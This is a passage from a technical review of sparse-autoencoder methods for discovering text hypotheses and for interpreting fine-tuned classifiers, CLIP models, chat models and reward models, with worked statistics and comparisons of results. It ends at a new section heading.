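Of the 100 headlines that activate the feature, 70 win, compared with 360 of the other 900, so $S(Z) = 0.70 - 0.40 = 0.30$. Of the 100 that fit the description, 60 win, compared with 370 of the rest, so $S(\hat{Z}) = 0.60 - 0.411 = 0.189$. Precision and recall are both 0.9, which gives $\delta = 0.1/0.9 = 0.111$ and a lower bound of 0.189. $S(\hat{Z})$ equals this bound because every active headline the description misses wins and every headline it wrongly includes loses.

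The bound is too loose to guarantee much for effects as small as those in the headline data. With precision and recall of 0.84 and the same frequencies, $\delta$ is 0.178, and only one of the 15 significant headline properties has a separation score above $\delta$.

The fidelity scores that Movva and colleagues report also can't be used directly, because they come from samples with equal numbers of strongly and weakly activating texts. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of texts, and its description fits 90% of those and 5% of the rest. The description's precision would be 95% in a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, but only 15% in the whole dataset, because inactive texts are much more common there.

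So the inequality is better read as a reason to want both predictive features and accurate descriptions. An experiment on 20 Yelp features supports this reading. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions of each feature and compared those with the highest and lowest fidelity. The higher-fidelity description predicted ratings more accurately for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the higher-fidelity description was about disputes over billing or refunds, and it explained 10% of the variation in held-out ratings. The lower-fidelity description was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem or complaint, and it explained 0.3%.

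The proof doesn't depend on where the feature comes from, so the inequality applies to a click classifier's features too. Task training could raise $S(Z)$ and still produce worse hypotheses if the features become harder to describe.

### Known topics and real outcomes

To test whether the method finds the right causes, Movva and colleagues built outcomes whose causes they knew. They took 11,979 Wikipedia articles and labelled an article positive if it belonged to any of the five most common categories, which include episodes of *The Simpsons* and Atlantic tropical cyclones. From the texts and this single label, a method should recover the five categories. Two more tests used fifteen Wikipedia categories and five subtopics of congressional bills. The scores are the average F1 between each recovered hypothesis and the true category:

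| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

BERTopic groups the embeddings into clusters and treats each cluster as a topic. NLParam is closer to the task-trained approach because it trains a small hidden layer to predict the outcome from the same embeddings. It then uses a language model to label each hidden unit and keeps a revised label only if it improves prediction.

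NLParam may score low because training on a shared label merges causes, since its network can predict the label without telling hurricanes from *The Simpsons*. But NLParam also labels its units differently, which may also lower its scores. The test probably also favours general-purpose embeddings, because topic is one of the things they represent best. On the bills, simple clustering did almost as well as the SAE, and when a language model compared the wording of the hypotheses with the true subtopics, it rated BERTopic's closer than the SAE's.

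The real datasets are harder, since nobody knows the right answer. Here Movva and colleagues asked each method for 20 hypotheses per dataset, put all 20 into one regression on held-out texts, and counted those that stayed significant after a correction for 20 tests. The table gives that count and, in brackets, how well the 20 hypotheses predict together, as AUC for headlines and speeches and as the share of variation explained for Yelp ratings:

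| Method | Headline clicks | Yelp ratings | Speaker's party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 of 60 |

The methods differ much less in prediction than in the count. Movva and colleagues capped NLParam and HypoGeniC at 20,000 training texts because both use a language model to check every text, whereas HypotheSAEs had 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speech excerpts. On headlines, the third dataset, all the methods had the same training data, and the gap was widest there.

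The count also includes hypotheses that express overlapping ideas. Six of the 15 significant Yelp hypotheses are about bad service or rude staff, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". With 10,000 held-out reviews, a regression can detect separate contributions from hypotheses that a restaurant owner would treat as the same complaint.

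The evidence that the hypotheses are useful is better. Three outside researchers rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches, and at least two of them found 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 helpful. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues also used 300 phrases that an earlier study had identified as partisan. Counts of those phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74. The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier study linked "oil companies" to Democrats, while HypotheSAEs proposed that Democrats criticise oil companies.

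Movva and colleagues also measured where predictive power is lost between the embeddings and the final descriptions. On the speeches, the only loss came from keeping 20 features out of 4,096, so the features left out probably included more predictive ones. On Yelp, most of the loss came at the description step. On headlines, the largest loss came from the SAE itself, where all 288 features together gave an AUC 0.08 lower than the original embeddings did. The variance argument predicts this kind of loss. Larger dictionaries didn't help, and Movva and colleagues suggest there may be too few headlines to train them.

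### The ablation with a supervised layer

The comparison with NLParam changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of training to predict the outcome. Movva and colleagues therefore replaced the SAE in their method with simpler sources of features and kept the description step the same. One was a hidden layer of 20 units trained to predict the outcome from the text embeddings, which makes its comparison with the SAE close to one between task-trained and general-purpose representations.

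| Source of features | Trained on the outcome | Sparse | Significant hypotheses | Mean fidelity | Mean predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | no | yes | 45 of 60 | 0.836 | 0.717 |
| Embedding dimensions | no | no | 30 of 60 | 0.545 | 0.706 |
| Principal components | no | no | 23 of 60 | 0.547 | 0.697 |
| Hidden layer of 20 units | yes | no | 27 of 60 | 0.640 | 0.699 |

The SAE features may have done better for reasons other than being learned without the outcome, because the supervised layer differs from the SAE in at least two other ways. It isn't sparse, and it has only 20 units, whereas the regression picks the best 20 from hundreds or thousands of SAE features.

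Sparsity alone could explain much of the gap in fidelity. Suppose the hidden units are linear, with values $h$ and output weights $w$, so that the prediction is $w^\top h$. For any invertible matrix $R$, we can mix the units into $Rh$ and change the weights to $(R^{-1})^\top w$, and the prediction stays the same:

$$\big((R^{-1})^\top w\big)^\top R h = w^\top R^{-1} R h = w^\top h.$$

The prediction loss therefore doesn't favor separate units for food poisoning and rude staff over two units that each respond to a mixture of them. Nonlinear units restrict which mixtures are possible, but the loss still doesn't reward one concept per unit. An SAE can use only a few features per text, so its training favors giving common concepts their own features.

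The other rows of the table also provide no evidence that training on the outcome makes units hard to describe. If it did, the supervised layer should have lower fidelity than the embedding dimensions and the principal components, which are also dense but never used the outcome. Its fidelity is higher, at 0.640 compared with about 0.55. Its count of significant hypotheses falls between theirs, though differences of a few hypotheses mean little.

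The supervised layer also can't use any information missing from the frozen embeddings it takes as input. A fairer comparison, which the table doesn't include, would fine-tune the embedding model on the outcome, train an SAE of the same size on the resulting embeddings, and leave selection and description unchanged.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports a similar pattern for language models that judge other models' answers. SAE-based methods extracted much more interpretable features from embeddings than the other methods tested, and remained competitive at prediction. This result also favours SAEs over other decompositions, but it does not establish which vectors to decompose.

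### Does separating features from the outcome widen the search?

Movva and colleagues attribute their higher count to the fact that HypotheSAEs learns its features separately from the prediction task, which they argue lets it explore a wider range of hypotheses. This is plausible because a network trained on clicks can discard any property that doesn't improve its predictions, while an SAE keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the embeddings.

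Their results show that learning features separately from the outcome isn't enough. Principal components are also computed without labels, yet they gave 23 significant hypotheses, compared with 27 from the supervised layer. BERTopic, which also forms its clusters without labels, tied with NLParam. The SAE is the only label-free source that clearly outperforms the supervised ones, so its sparsity and size probably matter at least as much as the separation.

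Separation lets one dictionary serve many outcomes, a practical advantage that these counts don't measure. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE, without labels, on a large collection of images embedded by CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. Because the space is shared, features can be named by comparing them with CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary, without showing examples to a language model. A classifier then learns to predict image labels from the named concepts, and a new classification task needs only a new classifier. *Glyph* (2026) describes a medical version, in which frozen SAEs turn embeddings of clinical images, reports and laboratory data into one sparse vector per case.

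Peng and colleagues, the five researchers who developed HypotheSAEs, make a broader argument for this kind of search. SAEs had done badly in two large evaluations. In one, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising basketball players' names, classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the original vectors. In the other, simple methods such as prompting beat SAEs at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output towards them. Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept at the start. Someone asking what drives clicks doesn't yet know which concept to name, and an SAE supplies a list of candidates to test. A candidate may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know predicts clicks.

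They add that discovery can tolerate unreliable features. If a feature misses half the headlines that express surprise, the researcher can still check every headline for surprise once the feature has been described. Checking can also weed out false leads, but it can't recover a concept that has no feature, because nobody will write a description of it. The argument is about what SAEs are good for, so it would apply equally to an SAE trained on a click classifier's vectors.

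### Testing every feature

The L1 regression also narrows the search. It keeps a fixed number of features, and when two carry similar information, it may drop the one that would have interested the researcher more. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, proposes testing every feature instead. He compares the usual practice of choosing a few measurements in advance to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight.

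In one of Carlson's examples, a random half of the participants receive some information and everyone then writes a reply. Carlson runs the replies through a language model with a ready-made SAE, pools the activations over each reply, and records whether each of about 10,000 features is present. He then tests whether each feature is more common in one group, and uses a language model to describe only the features that pass.

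With 10,000 tests at the usual 5% level, about 500 features would pass by chance even if the information had no effect. The strictest remedy limits the probability of even one false discovery, but it can hide real effects. Carlson limits the probability of $k$ or more. A simple rule shows why this helps. If each of $p$ tests uses the threshold $k\alpha/p$, the expected number of false discoveries is at most $k\alpha$, and by Markov's inequality

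$$\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ false discoveries}] \le \frac{k\alpha}{k} = \alpha.$$

For 10,000 tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.000005 when $k = 1$ and 0.00005 when $k = 10$. Carlson's procedure gains further power by resampling to account for correlations between features.

Because the SAE is ready-made, a few hundred texts can be enough, far fewer than are needed to train one, as HypotheSAEs does. But the guarantee covers only the features. Carlson scores their descriptions separately on held-out texts, while HypotheSAEs runs its significance test on the descriptions themselves. A ready-made dictionary also limits what can be discovered, since it can only test properties for which it has features.

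### What people prefer in a chatbot's answers

The most extensive use of general-purpose embeddings so far is on preference data, which records people's choices between two answers from a language model. Developers use this data to train models, often through a reward model that learns to predict people's choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked which properties of the answers people were choosing.

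Their SAE decomposes the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. It has only 32 features, and about four are active on each pair. Activations can be negative, so one feature can cover emojis in either answer, with the sign indicating which answer has more. Movva, Milli and colleagues describe the features before using any choices, so a developer can see what a dataset can measure before paying people to label it. A regression then estimates how each feature relates to the choices, holding the difference in length constant.

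In data from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots and one of seven sources studied, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the winning answers contained unsafe content. When the researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its other scores barely changed. This is stronger evidence that the feature matters than a correlation would be, because changing the labels changed what the model learned.

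A correct description of a feature can easily mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggested that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Political opposition is a less likely explanation, because most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

The 32 features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned on the choices, used to estimate the best achievable accuracy, reached 0.766. Movva, Milli and colleagues report that the features keep 84% of the embeddings' improvement over chance, which puts the embeddings at about 0.70. By this rough calculation, the SAE accounts for only about a third of the gap between the features and the reward model. The rest is the difference between the embeddings and the reward model, which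 a better SAE on the same embeddings couldn't close.

Some of that remainder may arise because the reward model is more flexible than the simpler predictor used with the embeddings. But some of it may be information that the embeddings lack. Movva, Milli and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Correctness may be what people care about most in those questions, and an SAE on the embeddings would probably miss it. To find out what information the reward model uses, researchers need to decompose its own vectors, as *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* does.

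## Features from models trained on the task

Decomposing a trained model's vectors shows what the model has learned to represent, which may differ from what drives the outcome in the world. The simplest case is a classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool for this kind of analysis, and tried it on a version of the language model BERT that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

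### Finding what goes with a classifier's mistakes

For each of the SAE's 6,144 features, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and counts them by true and predicted label, which gives a confusion matrix. The user chooses a pair of labels, and the tool ranks the features by the share of their articles that have this pair. Choosing Sci/Tech as the true label and Business as the prediction brings up the features most associated with that mistake. The user can also leave a label open, for example to look for mistakes of any kind.

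Suppose the classifier makes this mistake on 2% of all articles. A feature that is active on 200 articles, 30 of them with the mistake, has an error rate of 15% and is worth investigating. But a feature that is active on only two articles would have an error rate of 100% if the classifier made the mistake on both. Users therefore also need to check how often a feature is active, which the tool displays next to its error rate.

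Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature associated with Sci/Tech articles that the classifier labelled Business. Other features respond to sports statistics, hostages, or the Nintendo Wii and DS. Some of the features most associated with the World label are spurious or hard to interpret.

An SAE on general-purpose embeddings could also find subjects that the classifier often gets wrong, if the researcher used the classifier's errors as the target variable. But its features would describe the articles rather than the classifier. Embeddings might separate articles about game consoles from other technology news even if the classifier treats them all alike. A feature in the classifier's own vectors at least reflects information that the classifier has computed, and a researcher can delete the feature and see whether the predictions change. Kerrigan and colleagues don't run this test, and they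 note that their rankings show correlation rather than a causal effect.

The rankings also don't depend on how strongly a feature is active, although this can affect its meaning. One feature activates most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general. Another responds most to the Space Shuttle, but also responds weakly to the word "shuttled" and the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. A feature could therefore rank high for errors because of weak activations on articles that have little to do with its apparent meaning.

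In a small pilot evaluation, five PhD students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Some complained about the quality of the SAEs, partly because they could not reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own texts. Some also found apparent errors that looked reasonable, but the snippets on the screen were too short for them to tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. The pilot did not check whether the students' conclusions about the classifier were correct. It also did not include an SAE on BERT before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it which features the fine-tuning affected.

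### What fine-tuning could do to a feature

Fine-tuning could change how strongly features activate without changing their directions, which researchers call reweighting. It could change the directions, so that the model still represents a concept but a dictionary trained before fine-tuning no longer detects it correctly. It could add a direction for a concept that the pretrained model did not represent. Or it could leave the activation vectors almost unchanged and alter only how the output layer uses them.

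The model used to learn a dictionary limits what a study can find. A dictionary learned from the pretrained model has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning added, and one learned from the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have a feature for a concept that fine-tuning removed.

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) compared Mammo-CLIP, a model pretrained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports, with versions fine-tuned to detect either masses or suspicious calcifications, which are calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. The images came from a dataset of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients. Nakka trained a single SAE with 16,384 features on the final layer of the calcification model and used it for all versions.

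Fine-tuning moved the average activations for images with and without calcifications further apart. One feature, number 13867, came to dominate on the images with calcifications, and Nakka describes it as clinically meaningful. Nakka computed these averages on training images, where the separation may be larger than on new patients.

After fine-tuning, the features also matched the regions that annotators had marked more closely. Nakka took the ten features most active on positive images, drew boxes around their strongest activations, and scored each feature's boxes for precision, with 1 as a perfect score. The average score rose from 0.033 to 0.107 for calcifications and from 0.028 to 0.168 for masses, though three of the ten features for masses scored zero after fine-tuning.

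The pretrained model already contained much of the relevant information. With the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original vectors, it detected calcifications with an AUC of 0.933, compared with 0.979 after fine-tuning. For masses, the AUC rose from 0.763 to 0.855. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthened what the model had already learned, at least for calcifications. The pretrained model's localisation scores may be poor partly because the SAE's dictionary, which was learned from different vectors, doesn't fit the pretrained model's vectors.

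Another feature, 15699, responded to an irrelevant background region and stayed active in both classes, before and after fine-tuning. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model still partly relies on confounding information. That may be so, but a feature that is equally active on every image could act as a constant, which the output layer can cancel with its offset. Deleting this feature alone would show whether it matters, but Nakka deleted and kept features in groups. Keeping as few as ten nearly restored the original AUC in several cases, and deleting more than ten of the top features lowered it sharply. These groups can include features that are always active, because Nakka ranked features by their average activation in a class and not by the difference between classes.

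### Adapting CLIP with and without its old features

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained their SAE, PatchSAE, on pretrained CLIP's vectors for small patches of an image. It has 49,152 features and can show where in the image each one is active, such as on a dog's nose. They trained it with photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, and used it to study a way of adapting CLIP that learns only a few extra input tokens for each dataset and leaves the model's weights fixed.

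Feature activations changed only slightly, and the features CLIP already had could explain most of the gain in accuracy. The main change was in the mapping from features to classes. This is encouraging for the general-purpose route, because a regression from features to an outcome also learns a new mapping and leaves the features unchanged. But the design favours this result, because the model's weights were fixed and it had little opportunity to form new concepts. Any that it did form could only show up in the SAE's reconstruction error.

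In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied full fine-tuning on ImageNet, which updates every weight of CLIP's image encoder. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features, 16 of them active per image, on vectors from the original encoder and applied it to vectors from the fine-tuned one. They also tested two fine-tuning methods that penalise changes to the vectors. One applies an L2 penalty to the size of the change, and the other, SAE-FT, uses the SAE.

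| Version of CLIP | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on four shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning with L2 penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the vectors, so always guessing the average vector would score 1. After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary scored above 1, which is worse. Feature overlap is the share of an image's active features that are the same as in the original model, and it was only 19%. Morelli and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts.

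Their measurements show that the old dictionary stopped working, but this could happen without the model losing any concepts. For example, the dictionary would fail if fine-tuning rotated all the directions together. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount could also raise the reconstruction error without changing the variance.

Morelli and colleagues also report a measure of similarity called CKA, which fell to 0.40. For vectors $X$ before and $Y$ after fine-tuning, it is

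$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{cov}(X, Y)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathrm{cov}(X, X)\rVert_F\;\lVert \mathrm{cov}(Y, Y)\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the vectors or shifting them all by the same amount doesn't affect CKA, so neither can explain the fall. But reweighting can. In the worked example for the variance argument, training raised the scale of the task property from 1 to 3 and lowered that of the irrelevant property from 3 to 0.5. Both properties kept their directions, yet the formula gives

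$$\frac{(1\cdot 3)^2 + (3\cdot 0.5)^2}{\sqrt{1^4+3^4}\,\sqrt{3^4+0.5^4}} \approx 0.14.$$

Reweighting combined with a rotation could therefore produce both a failed dictionary and a low CKA. Researchers would have to train another SAE on the fine-tuned vectors and compare the two sets of features to find out how many concepts really disappeared and whether new ones replaced them.

SAE-FT shows what happens when training discourages new features. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in an image's vector and $\Delta z$ the change in its activations, and let $z^0$ and $z$ be the activations before and after. SAE-FT adds two penalties to the classification loss:

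$$\lambda_1 \lVert \Delta h - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta z\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{j:\,z^0_j = 0} |z_j|.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the change within what the old dictionary can express. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises features that were not active on the image in the original model. Since the SAE always keeps 16 features active, the easiest way to avoid this penalty is to change the strengths of the original 16. For example, the original model classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner, and its strongest feature was for schooners. After SAE-FT, the pirate ship feature was the strongest, and the schooner feature was still active but weaker.

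On ImageNet, SAE-FT was slightly more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, whose accuracy Morelli and colleagues took from earlier work. On the shifted test sets, SAE-FT did much better than ordinary fine-tuning. So this task apparently doesn't require many new features. The result also held on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which the original CLIP does very badly, whereas ImageNet might be an easy case because CLIP has seen so many everyday objects. On iWildCam, SAE-FT raised the F1 score averaged over classes from 8.7 to 49.6 out of 100, and ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 47.2.

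These results show that reweighting old features can be enough, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works this way, because SAE-FT's penalties make the model reuse those features. The SAE also accounts for little of the gain in accuracy. The L2 penalty did nearly as well on ImageNet and reached 48.1 on iWildCam.

Reweighting in this sense can also do more than give fixed features new coefficients. SAE-FT retrains the whole encoder, so it can change how strongly the pirate-ship feature responds to each image, whereas a regression on the original activations can only multiply the feature's activation by the same number for every image.

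### Looking for features that are new

Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, trained separate SAEs before and after fine-tuning, which in principle allows new features to appear. Nadipalli fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, Spotify app reviews and news headlines, with about 25,000 texts in each dataset. The SAEs had 1,024 features and covered layers 3, 6 and 12 of 12. For each SAE, Nadipalli took the three features with the highest variance and examined their activations on selected sentences.

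The clearest changes were in layer 12. Before fine-tuning on film reviews, the features examined there were active on most words of both a positive and a negative sentence. Afterwards, they were strongly active on the negative sentence, which described a predictable plot and terrible acting, and almost inactive on the positive one. After fine-tuning on news headlines, the features responded to words about food, one of the five categories. High variance in the last layer was therefore associated with the label, as the variance argument suggests. In layer 6, fine-tuning shifted the activations towards punctuation and the markers at the start and end of a text.

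The results for layer 3 are harder to reconcile. Nadipalli concludes that early layers mostly keep their general representations, and the average vector in layer 3 hardly changed direction. Yet the features examined went from prepositions and articles to words such as "cast", "plot" and "director". This may be because two SAEs trained separately can learn different features, or rank them differently, even from similar vectors. The pretrained model might have had a feature for words about films that was only the fourth most variable. Without matching features across the SAEs, Nadipalli's comparison doesn't show whether a feature is new or has moved up the ranking.

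A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B and of its chat version. Each feature has a single activation $f_j$ on a given input but a separate direction $d_j$ for each model. With an offset $b$ for each model as well, the crosscoder approximates the two models' vectors $h$ as

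$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a feature's base direction has length zero, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's vectors. Earlier work took such features to be concepts that chat training had introduced. To sort the features, it used the score

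$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a feature that exists only in the chat model and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both. Minder and colleagues count features above 0.9 as chat-only.

The older crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make a shared concept look new. The penalty on each feature is $\lambda f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. Suppose a concept, when present, adds 3 to the chat model's vector and 0.9 to the base model's vector. Its true score is 0.85, which is too low for the concept to count as chat-only. But with $\lambda = 2$, shrinkage lowers each contribution by 1, with a minimum of zero. The chat contribution becomes 2, the base contribution becomes 0, and the score rises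 to 1.

The L1 penalty can also split one concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty on a shared feature is $\lambda f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$, the same as the total penalty on two separate features with the same directions and activations. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointing in the same direction.

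To detect such cases, they measured how much of each chat-only feature is present in the base model's vectors. They found the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's chat contribution that best fits the base vectors, did the same for the chat vectors, and divided the first multiple by the second. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder's chat contribution is 2. If the concept has the same direction in both models and nothing else interferes, the multiples are $0.9/2 = 0.45$ for the base model and $3/2 = 1.5$ for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.3, so the concept is 30% as strong in the base model, although the crosscoder's score implied that it was absent.

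The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and many of them failed such tests. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs instead of penalising them all. This training does not push useful base directions to zero, and splitting a concept would use two of the crosscoder's limited active features instead of one. Its chat-only features showed almost no sign of either problem. They include features for false information, for personal questions put to the model and for several kinds of refusal. Minder and colleagues also found that these features help explain the difference between the two models' predictions.

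This is the best evidence here that further training can create features. The test checks for the chat direction in the base vectors, so it might count a concept as new when chat training had only moved it to a completely different direction. But the top-k crosscoder's training should favor representing such a concept with a single shared feature.

Features introduced by narrower training can be harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for differences between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. It found a relevant feature in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested. An earlier method called DSF succeeded on six, and ordinary top-k crosscoders on four or five, depending on how many features could be active. A feature counted only if both the texts that activated it most and the effect of steering the model with it supported its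 link to the fine-tuning. These tests show that the feature matters to the model's behaviour, but the pretrained model might have had it too. The ordinary crosscoders' low scores show that a dictionary built for reconstruction can easily miss the effect of task training when that training changes the vectors only a little.

### When a general dictionary could be enough

If task training only changes how the output layer uses existing features, a researcher doesn't need the task-trained model to find those features. A regression on features from a general-purpose model can learn the same mapping if the dictionary is large enough to include the relevant features and there are enough labelled examples to select them.

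If training strengthens existing features, general-purpose representations can still work, but the dictionary has to pick up properties the model represents weakly, and the features may be less accurate. For example, a general-purpose model might have a weak feature for food poisoning that also responds to any other mention of illness. Fine-tuning on restaurant ratings could make the feature's activation follow actual complaints about the food, perhaps without changing its direction. A researcher might still get the right hypothesis from the general-purpose feature, since they can check its description against the texts, but the feature might not be selected because it predicts ratings less well.

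If training creates a feature for a property that the general-purpose vectors don't encode, neither better feature selection nor a larger dictionary will recover it. But if the new feature combines existing ones, such as "exactly one of A and B", a regression with interaction terms could find it.

A missing feature can also distort the role of the others. In the network that Boursier and Flammarion analyse, the output weights on the features it has already learned compensate for the one it hasn't, and they reach their correct values only once the network learns it. Similarly, a regression on a dictionary that lacks a relevant feature may attribute that feature's effect to features correlated with it.

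The CLIP results suggest that existing features often suffice for recognising objects. The chat results suggest that some training creates features, but chat training differs from training on an outcome such as clicks. A refusal feature may reflect what the chat model is about to do, which was of little use to the base model. The chat results therefore don't show that a click classifier would learn properties of headlines that a general-purpose model lacks. Testing this for a particular task requires changing the model while keeping the dictionary's training and the selection step the same, as Dugan and colleagues did with AI-written text.

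### Reward models

Task training may add something important to reward models, since a fine-tuned reward model predicted people's choices better than the embeddings in Movva, Milli and colleagues' study did. An SAE can decompose a finished reward model, but in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build one into the model before training it on preferences. They call this design SARM.

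Zhang and colleagues begin with a pretrained Llama 3 model and train a top-k SAE on its middle layer, using about a billion tokens of general web text. They give the SAE only the vector at the last token of each sentence, because they want features that describe a whole sentence rather than single words. They then discard the layers above the SAE and attach a linear output to its activations. Finally, they freeze the SAE's encoder and train the linear output and the layers below the SAE on 80,000 pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred.

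The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the feature activations at its last token:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same request, the model's probability that people prefer $a$ is

$$\sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^a - z_i^b)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A researcher can therefore read off exactly how much each feature contributed to a choice, which SAEfarer's correlations can't show.

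The design combines a general dictionary with task-trained vectors. Preference training cannot change the encoder, but it can change the vectors the encoder receives and therefore which texts activate a feature. A feature description written before this training might no longer be accurate. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the trained reward model on a separate preference dataset and asking GPT-4o to describe the features from the texts that activated them there.

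| Feature | GPT-4o's description, abridged | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive content | −0.00083 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The descriptions may be too favorable, although the signs are what a developer would hope for. The texts for the "ethical considerations" feature include a routine offer to answer any further questions. The feature might partly respond to the polite way chatbots end their answers, and rewarding that would be much less reassuring. Similarly, the texts for "derogatory and offensive content" include a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. GPT-4o still reported no clear exceptions for either feature. Measuring description fidelity on new texts would show how accurate the descriptions are.

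Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of a feature linked to safety. The scores of good answers to safety-related requests rose, and the scores of all other answers barely changed. Some of this follows from the design, because multiplying a feature's weight by $c$ changes an answer's reward by $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore tests whether the feature is active on good answers to safety-related requests and on few others, and it seems to be.

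Building the SAE into SARM did not noticeably harm accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2.

Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the best score to 68.4, and training the SAE on all tokens instead of the last one lowered it to 71.5. Features learned without any preference data can therefore make a good starting point for a reward model. But all three versions train the layers below the encoder on preferences, so their scores don't measure how well the general-purpose features would predict people's choices on their own. Freezing those layers and training only the linear output would test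 this.

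## A direct comparison on detecting AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues compared three detectors of AI-written text, in the closest thing to a controlled test of the two routes. BASE-SAE applies Gemma Scope's ready-made dictionaries to the pretrained Gemma-2-2B, FT-SAE trains those dictionaries further on the task's texts, and FT-MODEL+SAE does the same for a version of the model fine-tuned as a detector. FT-MODEL+SAE was the most accurate on text like its training data but usually the least accurate on other text.

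### How the detectors work

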